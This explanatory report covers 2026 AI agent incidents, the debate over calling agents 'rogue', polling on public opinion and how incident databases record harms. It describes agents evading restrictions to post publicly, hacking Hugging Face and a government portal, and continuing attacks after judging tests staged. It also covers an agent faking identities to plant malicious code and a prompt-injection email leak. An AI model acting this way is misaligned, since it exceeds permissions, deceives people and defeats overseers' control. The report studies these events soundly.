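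For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases that included a data loss. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI system, and 36% of them assigned some to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the figure is calculated. All participants read the same wording, so the experiment can't show that the word "rogue" causes this shift.

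In court, blame assigned to an AI might end up with the company or the victim. Suppose a juror assigns 40% of the fault for a $100,000 loss to the victim, 40% to the company and 20% to the AI. If the AI's entire share goes to the company, the victim remains 40% at fault and can recover $60,000. If the juror splits the AI's share equally between them, the victim is 50% at fault and, in some American states, recovers nothing.

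### The case against the word

In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures important issues. Moody still took the incidents seriously, and described agents impersonating people to achieve their goals.

Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, went further and argued that the word lets companies like OpenAI avoid blame. Higgins took "rogue" to mean independently deciding to do something prohibited, and argued that OpenAI's agents had broken into government databases because nobody had prohibited it. The main evidence is a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that mentions a review of the agents' internet use. This is weak evidence, because a company can review its agents' internet use whether or not it had restricted them. Higgins also suspected that OpenAI wanted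 to see whether the agents would turn to hacking, but the company could just as well have failed to consider the possibility. The stronger part of the argument, about blame, holds either way, because if OpenAI did forget to forbid hacking, that omission was its own.

The most powerful critic is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him about the OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026), an article on the conservative news site Townhall, quotes his answer. He promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said companies had announced that agents broke loose, but in many cases the audit trails showed that "they were instructed to go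 do things and they did it". He added that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

Ferguson had taken a narrow view of AI companies' liability before. In his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. According to Brinsa's summary, he held that the provider of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. This is consistent with what he said in Austin, because Rytr's customers would have done the deceiving, while OpenAI was running its own agents.

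His remarks were not a legal ruling, but the agency was already investigating. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reported an FTC official's announcement of an industry-wide inquiry on 30 September. By 15 October the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

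The hammer comparison works best when one company both builds and runs the agent. PocketOS was both the agent's user and the victim, so Ferguson's principle, taken literally, would make PocketOS bear the consequences and excuse Anthropic, Cursor and Railway. Calling an agent a tool can therefore protect a company, just as calling it rogue can. Amazon relied on much the same reasoning when it attributed the Kiro outage to a misconfigured role.

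### What "user error" hides

The opposing view is that agents pursue goals by means nobody chose for them, which the terms "tool" and "user error" leave out. In the Australian case, according to a New York Times report that Higgins quotes, OpenAI had directed its systems to do fairly mundane data collection, and they resorted to hacking when they had trouble getting the data from websites. Ferguson compared such cases to a man who tells his computer to hack a website and is shocked when it does, but the reported instruction here was to collect data, not to hack.

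*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has a clearer example. OpenAI had explicitly told an internal model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent about an hour getting around its restrictions so that it could post publicly on GitHub. It violated a prohibition, as Higgins's definition of "rogue" requires, though the definition also leaves the question of whether software can decide anything independently.

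IST also describes a case that fits Ferguson's view much better. Anthropic told its model Claude to find a hidden piece of text in what the prompt called a simulated environment with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the internet connected, and Claude got into the systems of real organisations. It was doing roughly what people had told it to do, in an environment they had described wrongly. But in one run, Claude noted in its reasoning that an action would be a real attack if the internet was real, then concluded that everything was staged and continued.

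IST found that the incidents it studied, including OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, shared three conditions: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some route to the internet. People were responsible for all three. An incident can therefore involve both unintended behaviour by the agent and negligence by the company, and blaming only one will lead to an incomplete remedy. If Amazon only corrects a role, for example, the next agent with legitimate access may still choose to delete something. Docker, a software company, argued that Amazon's explanation, "user error, not AI", was incomplete, although Docker was also promoting its own way of limiting agents' access.

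Brinsa suggests asking separately what an agent's instructions allowed and what its access allowed. The PocketOS agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access its token gave it. The broken rules are a reason to examine the model, and the excessive access is a reason to examine PocketOS and Railway. Describing the incident as "the agent ignored its instructions and used a token that could delete everything" covers both problems, whereas "the agent went rogue" leaves out the companies' role.

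Ferguson and IST also want similar evidence. Ferguson relies on audit trails, though he did not specify which ones. IST asks what the prompts in these tests said, because only the prompts can show whether the problem was the model's behaviour or badly written limits.

The answer could decide some legal cases. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws fit agents poorly. The main US statute applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission, so a company could defend itself by showing that it never intended its agent to break in. That defence is much less useful against the FTC, which has acted against companies for failing to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data. A company that tells the FTC its agent was out of control may be admitting that it failed to take such measures.

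## Does the public divide over AI agent incidents?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and disclosures of other incidents continued through September. Polls give little sign that these incidents split Americans into opposing camps. Large majorities of Democrats and Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control. They disagree more about whether AI is developing too fast and whether the government has done enough about it, but those disagreements predate July.

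### Three meanings of polarisation

People use "polarisation" for three things. Opinions can move apart, so that more people hold extreme views and fewer are in between. Opinions can line up with political party, which political scientists call sorting. And people on opposing sides can come to dislike each other, whether or not their views are far apart.

Americans' opinions about AI's impact were not moving apart in the months before the disclosures. Detecting such a change requires a survey that asks the same question twice and reports the full range of answers, as Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does. The centre asked 1,330 American adults in February and March, and 1,320 in June and July, what impact AI would have on the country over the next ten years. The share answering "very positive" went from 7% to 8%, and "very negative" from 22% to 21%. The share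 expecting good and bad effects to be about equal rose from 32% to 35%.

Sorting shows up in the gap between the parties, which can change while the national average stays the same. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the parties had swapped places, with 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans expressing confidence, although the overall figure had stayed at about 46%.

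The swap probably has more to do with the presidency than with anything an agent did. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made AI development central to his economic programme. Opinions of the companies had also begun to split by party before July. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Axios (2026) reported from the same poll that Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though the company had quarrelled with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models.

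Researchers usually measure hostility by asking people to rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly they feel towards those who agree with them and those who don't. Nobody seems to have done this for opinions about AI. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% to 30% between late 2024 and August 2026, but this measures anger at the technology rather than at other people.

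There are two reasons to doubt that the hostility is strong. First, neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll in which 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Second, AI was a low priority for most voters, at least before July. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

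### Opinion before and after the disclosures

The best direct comparison comes from two polls, both titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In the first (2026), taken on 19–23 March, 55% of 1,397 adults expected more harm. In the second, taken on 24–27 September, 53% of 1,202 adults did. The second poll came after the Hugging Face breach, the German wiki story and OpenAI's disclosure of six more incidents.

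Given the two margins of error, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, so a large rise in pessimism is unlikely. Pessimism had risen sharply earlier, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. But the question is about daily life, and people could become much more worried about agents hacking companies without expecting those hacks to affect their own daily lives.

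The September poll also found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The last two findings are compatible, because someone can worry about both threats and still worry more about people misusing AI. But a headline based on only one of them would misrepresent how much the public fears agents.

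Comparing results from different pollsters is even riskier. AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults on 24–28 September about the pace of AI development in the United States, and 64% said it was too fast. Concern seems to have risen slightly compared with a January Fox News poll, in which 6 in 10 registered voters thought the *use* of AI was moving too quickly. But it seems to have fallen compared with an earlier YouGov poll, reported by TechRadar, in which 71% said AI development was happening too quickly. The pollsters worded their questions differently and surveyed different groups, so neither comparison tells us much.

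The party figures are easier to read side by side.

| Survey, 2026 | View | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February–20 March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 53% |
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% | 59% | 52% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 80% | 58% |
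| Rutgers University, 5 July–1 August | AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks | 59% | 62% | 57% |
| Labow, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |

The gap between the parties ranges from 5 to 24 points and depends more on the question than on the date. It is small when people say what they want done and large when they judge what a Republican government has done so far or a pace the president has championed. Even on those questions, most Republicans share the Democrats' view.

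That agreement also predates the disclosures. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, covered in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, found that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. The parties disagree on some methods, however. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone.

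### Why the dates don't settle the cause

Even if the September figures had been much higher than those in March, the Hugging Face breach would be only one possible reason. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that electricity prices were also surging, towns were fighting data centres, people feared for their jobs, and candidates from both parties were campaigning against AI expansion. Some of the other news resulted from the incidents, such as the promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development of the most advanced models. This makes it even harder to separate the effect of the breach from the effect of what people said about it.

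In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who would oppose a data centre in their community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September. The timing alone doesn't establish that the agent incidents caused this rise, because opposition was already growing. Annenberg had recorded an increase from 49% to 61% between its two surveys, the second of which ended only three days after Hugging Face announced its breach. Opposition rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, and the gap between them narrowed from 18 points to 15.

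Annenberg's design is better than most because the same 1,241 people answered both surveys. Among them, opposition to data centres rose by 12.5 points (95% interval 9 to 16), and this rise can't be due to a change in who was surveyed. Other news could still have contributed to it, though.

The Rutgers survey's 5,154 respondents answered between 5 July and 1 August, and Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The researchers could therefore compare people who answered just before the announcement with people who answered just after it, when little else had changed. If half the sample fell on each side, the smallest difference they could detect would be about 3 points, or somewhat larger after weighting. They would have to check that early and late respondents were similar, because Rutgers filled quotas from an online panel instead of drawing a random sample.

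An experiment would be better still. Researchers could give a random half of the participants a news report about the breach and the other half an unrelated story, then ask everyone the same questions that day and again a month later. Testing whether the report makes the parties' views differ more would take a large sample. Even with 800 Democrats and 800 Republicans, the margin of error on the difference between the parties' reactions would be about 10 points. The experiment would also measure the effect of only one report, not of months of coverage.

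The closest existing work is *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) by Engagious, a firm that tests political messages on focus groups. In July and August, Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservative and liberal men and women. It found that one story in favour of safety guardrails worked with all four groups. The story began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face breach, and ended with future catastrophes. This suggests that a message that includes the breach can appeal to both sides, but not that the breach itself persuaded anyone, since participants heard it only as part of the story.

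### What people write online

Online discussion gives faster results than polls, but it comes only from people who chose to post. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to pick out about 575,000 posts about harm from AI and sort them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

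They checked the filter on 100 posts, half of which it had accepted. Of the accepted posts, 70% were about AI harm, so roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 posts accepted in the full collection may not be. Two researchers found one relevant post among the 50 the filter had rejected. That is only 3% of the relevant posts in the sample, but rejected posts outnumber accepted ones by about nine to one in the full collection. If the filter wrongly rejected one in 50 of those, it would have missed around 100,000 posts, or a fifth of the relevant ones, though one post is too few for a firm estimate.

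Most of the posts were about everyday problems. A post could have several tags, and the model tagged 45% as user frustration, 16% as errors and fabrications, and 14% as psychological distress. Posts about out-of-control agents rose steeply in early 2026, as tools such as OpenClaw spread. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their home directory.

The sharpest spikes were in posts grieving for a lost AI companion. These posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew an older model that some users had grown attached to, and again in February 2026, when the company retired the older model for good. There were only about 8,500 such posts in all, and more than half came from three forums. A surge in online distress about AI can therefore follow a company's product decision, with no agent incident involved.

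The data can't show whether the public is divided. Rowe and colleagues kept only posts about harm, which leaves out anyone who is content, and they excluded replies, where people argue with each other. Their collection ends on 30 June, before the Hugging Face breach. Reddit's users are also younger, more male and more educated than the public. To measure division, researchers would have to classify posts by position, follow the same users over time and record how those users treat people who disagree with them.

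People who comment on a product may also worry about different things from people who use it. Yu, Wu and Lan (2026), in *When Nobody Around Is Real*, studied Social.AI, an app where a person posts to a crowd of AI followers. They analysed 883 public comments from social media, app reviews and news sites, then asked 20 people to use the app for a week and keep a diary. The commenters worried about fake companionship and the "death of the Internet". The diarists treated the agents as company, and some enjoyed it at first, but many tired of the flattery and repetitive replies.

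Yu and colleagues describe the public comments as more sceptical, but only some of them were. The largest category, with 238 comments, was about risks. Of the 163 comments that only gave a verdict, however, 96 were favourable and 67 were not. The commenters and the diarists were different people, so using the app may not explain why their views differed. Asking the same people before and after a week's use would show whether their views changed.

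### Moltbook

In early 2026, people shared posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence that machines were plotting against humans, though people had written or prompted many of the posts. Scott Shambaugh cited a Tsinghua estimate that humans were behind 54% of the network's activity.

As with the attack on Shambaugh, a person could have typed such a post or told an agent to write it, or an agent could have written it without being asked. The post is evidence of how agents behave when left alone only in the last case, and even then it shows what they write rather than what they would do. Models learn from human text, which includes much science fiction about machine revolts.

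The 54% is also an average over all activity, while the posts that spread were the most dramatic. People who want attention have more reason than an agent to write something dramatic, so the human share of those posts may well have been higher.

Enthusiasts and alarmed readers both gained from taking the posts at face value. Enthusiasts saw agents organising themselves as a sign of how far the technology had come, which was useful to anyone building or selling it. People worried about AI saw the same posts as evidence that the danger had arrived. Both groups accepted the claim that most needed checking, that agents had written the posts on their own. It was more likely that people were playing a game, but that explanation was less useful to both groups.

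This kind of agreement can mislead outsiders because the two opposed groups are relying on the same posts, as in a cascade, but seem to have confirmed the same fact independently.

### What the experts took from the same incidents

Experts disagreed more clearly than the public did. Those who worry about losing control of AI saw the summer's incidents as confirmation of their fears. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* argued from the Hugging Face breach and the disclosures that soon followed that developers need better monitoring and ways to shut models down during tests, because in every case they took days, weeks or months to notice the incident. It also argued that better tests won't be enough, since models in ordinary use have internet access too.

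Its best evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In one test, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The institute said nobody had specifically prompted this behaviour. The agent might have believed it was in a simulation, but at one point it carried on after noting that it was on "real GitHub".

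Transformer concluded that developers can't stop models from taking such opportunities. The incidents support only the weaker claim that developers can't *reliably* stop them. All the incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards removed, and a list of failures leaves out the tests in which models behaved well. The weaker claim is still serious because a single failure can harm a real company.

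Critics of corporate power focused on the companies instead. Higgins blamed OpenAI in arguing against the word "rogue", and Andrew Ferguson, Trump's FTC chairman, holds a version of the same view, so it is not confined to one party. It also has a receptive audience, since 74% of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Advocates of faster development treated the incidents as something companies could fix without new laws. Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). On 29 September he announced that industry leaders had agreed to voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments and stricter internal controls. These partly meet what Transformer wanted, but a company can drop a voluntary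 measure when it becomes expensive. A week later, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted the government to write new regulations.

People in the AI industry have also questioned the speed of development, so the camps don't divide neatly into companies and their critics. In July 2026 employees raised the issue in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and by the autumn company leaders were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. The letter came before the German wiki story and OpenAI's September disclosures, so neither can have prompted it.

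The public also does not divide the way experts do. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. At least 46% therefore held both views, which experts usually present as alternatives. Claims Journal noted that it is unclear which view these people would put first.

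## What do incident databases record, and which incidents draw a response?

The agent incidents described so far became famous, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens after an AI system causes harm. Public incident databases cover far more cases, and researchers have used them to study who responds and how. But the databases rely mostly on news reports, so they miss many incidents and list some several times.

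### How an event becomes a record

The AI Incident Database is modeled on the shared accident records that aviation investigators have long kept. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) largely credits those records for safer flying. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A product manager planning a recommender system for children could use the AI database to look up what had gone wrong with earlier ones.

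Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database. Human editors decide whether it describes an incident, which they define as an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. They give each incident a number and file later reports of the same event under it. They don't investigate the allegations. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it is often impossible to know whether the harm would have happened without the AI. One classification scheme lets experts mark a technical cause as "known" or only "potential", but by 2024 they had applied it to 188 of more than 750 incidents.

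An entry in the AI Incident Database depends heavily on its source, as Incident 1828 shows. In late October 2026, agents run by Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety, tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. The database based its entry on Epoch AI's own report, which named no models because Epoch AI had not verified which were involved. The entry's title therefore names the testing company but no model developer.

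The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the 5,866 submissions it had received by spring 2026. The database held 1,460 incidents at that time. The newest record in early December was number 1861, but that is a serial number, and the true count may differ slightly.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public, and volunteers around the world maintain it. It includes controversies as well as harms. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) preferred it to the AI Incident Database for its breadth and detail. AIAAIC's complete entries include what happened after the incident.

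The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software instead of submissions. A news service supplies groups of articles about the same event. Language models then label each group, discard unrelated news, and write a summary and a reason for the label. This lets the monitor cover far more news than volunteers could, but the entries need checking. The OECD summary of the PocketOS deletion reports "significant data loss" and doesn't mention that Railway recovered the data. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* gives "disruption of critical infrastructure" as the reason for its label. That is an odd reason because Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models, and the same entry lists the harm as economic and reputational.

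Two newer collections cover only agents. As of October 2026, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database listed 30 incidents since 2022. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a collection of 487 records from the same years.

Scope probably explains much of this gap. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* includes events in which an agent acted, was the source of harm, or was the target of it, and it counts driving systems as agents. It also includes attacks that researchers have only demonstrated. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. The registry labels this incident "demonstrated" because nobody had documented harm to a customer, and labels Replit's deletion of Jason Lemkin's database "realized". Enkrypt AI sells AI security, so it benefits from a long list, but it requires a source and a verbatim quotation for every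 record.

| Collection | What it collects | Latest size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms from AI | Numbers up to 1861, December 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation | 1,060 complete entries before December 2024 |
| OECD monitor | AI incidents and hazards in the news | More than 17,000, September 2026 |
| Agent Incident Registry | Harms and demonstrated attacks involving agents | 487, September 2026 |
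| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | Agent incidents since 2022 | 30, October 2026 |

### What never gets in

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel. If the making of a record counts as part of disclosure, it has five stages:

1. Detection: someone notices the harm.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Disclosure: a record of the harm survives and reaches a person who reports it.
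4. Capture: the database picks up the report.
5. Scope: the report fits the database's definition.

An incident has to pass all five stages to be recorded, so the chances multiply. If each stage lets through 90% of the incidents that reach it, the database will hold 59% of all incidents. If each lets through only 50%, it will hold 3%. These figures are invented, but they show how easily a database can mislead readers about which harms are common. If two kinds of harm were equally common but passed each stage at these two rates, the first would appear about 19 times as often as the second.

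The harms most likely to enter a database are sudden, new, obviously due to AI and reported in English, with a victim who complains in public. Examples include a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral and a fatal crash of a self-driving car. Biased algorithms that come to light through lawsuits, and incidents that a government keeps quiet for security reasons, have a moderate chance of being recorded. Slow, diffuse harm to people with little power is unlikely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

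Some agent incidents are more likely than others to become public. The PocketOS incident had a high chance because the company's founder had an audience and a dramatic story to tell. An agent's misbehavior inside an AI company may never become public unless the company discloses it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of such cases, includes 21 from the system cards Anthropic publishes about its models and only 3 from an OpenAI blog post. That difference may have more to do with how much each company publishes than with how its agents behave. It also includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously, and it warns that there may be much more severe ones that companies did not report or did not catch.

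Agents make attribution even harder, because people may recognise that an agent did something without learning whose it was. In October 2026, a volunteer reported apparent agents searching historical newspapers across five archives. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists the case as "Model and operator unknown".

Incident databases also cover testing poorly. In MIT's charts of the AI Incident Database, which rely on a language model's classification of the entries, only 2% of incidents concern systems that had not yet been deployed. Yet some of the most alarming agent incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face breach, happened during tests. There are probably many more that nobody outside the companies knows about.

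### What gets in more than once

The Hugging Face breach shows the opposite error, in which one event is counted as several. The AI Incident Database groups reports of the breach under one number, 1604, but the OECD's monitor has several entries for it under different headlines. The monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it can count articles published more than four days apart as separate events. News of the breach came out in instalments, so it was especially likely to be split.

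Duplicates can make up most of an incident count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general.

The AI Incident Database can instead undercount harms by grouping many of them under one number. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many families suffered, and the government resigned. The database counts all of this as one incident (number 101), just as it counts Summer Yue's deleted emails as one incident (number 1542).

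Researchers can clean up the records before counting. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor in September 2026, removed the hazards and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents, although the OECD monitor alone had listed more than 17,000 incidents and hazards.

### Why a count is not a rate

Even a database without duplicates could not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

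recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × chance that a harm gets recorded

Suppose people use agents three times as much as last year, each use is half as likely to cause harm, and journalists are twice as likely to report any harm. The number of reported incidents triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3). Someone who read that number as a rate would conclude that agents had become three times as dangerous, even though the risk per use had halved.

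Recorded incidents involving chatbots and self-harm may have risen faster than harmful conversations did. Matching entries in the OECD's database rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of conversations from usage data and OpenAI's tests of its own models. By their estimate, Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of them. In 2025, it did so in about 4 million out of 12 million. The number of harmful conversations rose, but their share of the total fell from about 60% to 33%.

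These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. Allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% chance that harm per conversation had fallen while use rose, and a 10% chance that both had risen. In the remaining cases, the trends were too weak to classify. Mengesha and colleagues still had much better data than anyone studying agents, because OpenAI had published how many of its users have such conversations. An equivalent for agents would be the number of tasks in which an agent could have deleted something important.

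How likely an incident is to be recorded also depends on what editors look for. The AI Incident Database added 148 records between May and July 2026, and at least 15 were about Kosovo, a country of under 2 million people. Atherton, who edits the database, had seen reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election and then searched local coverage for earlier cases (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The search preserved incidents that foreign media had ignored, but the resulting cluster provides almost no evidence of how common such videos are in Kosovo.

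Only 11 of the 148 records were in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and some of those involved criminals using AI for phishing or extortion. The dates when records were added are also a poor guide to trends. Yue's agent deleted her emails in February, but the record was added between May and July, in a batch that also included harms dating back to 2020.

The number of reports about an incident is also a poor measure of public interest, although McGregor expected it to reflect that interest when the database began. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that one busy contributor often submits most of the reports on an incident. One such contributor said they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

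### What people do after an incident

The databases are more useful for studying what follows an incident, as long as researchers don't treat the entries as a representative sample. Xiao and colleagues studied all 1,060 complete AIAAIC entries from before December 2024. They identified ten kinds of response from 200 incidents that had led to more than verbal responses, then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to search every incident's summary and linked articles for each kind.

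| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Statement by the responsible party | 51% |
| Investigation | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% |
| Fine, prosecution, dismissal or other penalty | 11% |
| Change to the AI's design | 11% |
| Public outcry | 9% |
| New law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| End of a product or feature | 4% |

The statements that Xiao and colleagues counted include denials as well as apologies. In one case, Tesla released a car's logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. The 7% figure for new laws and policies overstates how often governments acted. It covers 79 incidents, and in 29 of them companies changed their own policies. In one, TikTok added a Dutch version of its privacy policy after users complained. Governments and regulators changed laws or policies in 54 incidents, or about 5%.

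Public outcry was rarer than the famous cases suggest. The count of 95 incidents that caused an outcry may be too low, because a news article about a faulty product won't always mention angry posts. The table also can't show whether outcry brings about change. Testing that would require comparing these 95 incidents with others that did similar harm but caused no outcry.

The counts for rarer responses are also less certain. In a sample that Xiao and colleagues checked by hand, the model identified the type of response correctly 87% of the time. If it wrongly labeled 3% of the incidents that had no new law or policy as having one, about 30 of the 79 incidents with that label would be mistakes.

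Richards and colleagues studied which incidents draw a response, using 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The database defines a response as a public, official statement from whoever built or ran the system. Its editors began tagging responses in 2023, hoping that companies would explain what had gone wrong, as they often do in cybersecurity. The editors had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents, but only 5 of those reports met the definition, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay. Richards and colleagues found that even in these five, the companies disclosed almost nothing about what they had learned.

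One study found statements in half of all incidents, and the other found five official responses in total. The results differ mainly because Xiao and colleagues counted anything the responsible party said in public, while the definition of an official response excludes quotes that a journalist had to ask for. So companies often say something about an incident but rarely volunteer an explanation.

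Most of the other 158 tagged reports were about victims, parents and lawmakers, or quoted companies answering questions. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or run the AI make up 9% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a tagged response. Most of them involve deepfakes. In 2023, for example, fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school led parents to organise, the police to investigate and members of Congress to reintroduce a bill. Richards and colleagues suggest that people mobilised because the victims had no one to hold to account.

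That gap is too large to be chance in a group of 48, but the tagging may have contributed to it. When there is no company to respond, an editor looking for a response will find only other people's reactions. A second result is weaker because chance alone could produce it. Incidents in which one organisation had both built and run the AI were 45% of the database but only 33% of those with responses. That is about 16 of the 48, about six fewer than expected if responses had nothing to do with who ran the system.

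The victim's status may also affect the response. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay abused its users, but it opened an official inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Severe harm did not guarantee a response either. They found very few responses in cases where governments had used AI on the public, even though some people had been wrongly arrested.

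When something went wrong with a big technology company's language model that another business had deployed, Richards and colleagues found no response from the model's developer. The PocketOS agent incident was such a case, and ABC News's coverage included no comment from Anthropic. This is a reason to look beyond companies' public statements to the documents they are required to publish.

### What companies tell investors

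American law requires publicly traded companies to describe their main risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. They must include any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. Such disclosure can change behaviour. For example, injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

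Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether AI companies' filings warn of the kinds of harm that their systems cause. They used the 1,901 incidents involving a company with suitable filings from both before and after the incident. A language model sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100. The researchers then looked for each incident's type of risk in the company's filings.

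In half of the incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. In another 44%, it mentioned the risk both before and after. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as security flaws and false answers, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. One of Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but none covered the 60–80% drop in traffic that changes to Google's search engine caused at independent Turkish news sites.

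Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm when it could cost them money, which fits the pattern. If a company's warnings had nothing to do with the type of harm, its filings would be expected to mention about 29% of the harms to society beforehand by chance, but they mentioned 1%. But the study measured only what companies wrote, so it can't show that these harms cost them nothing.

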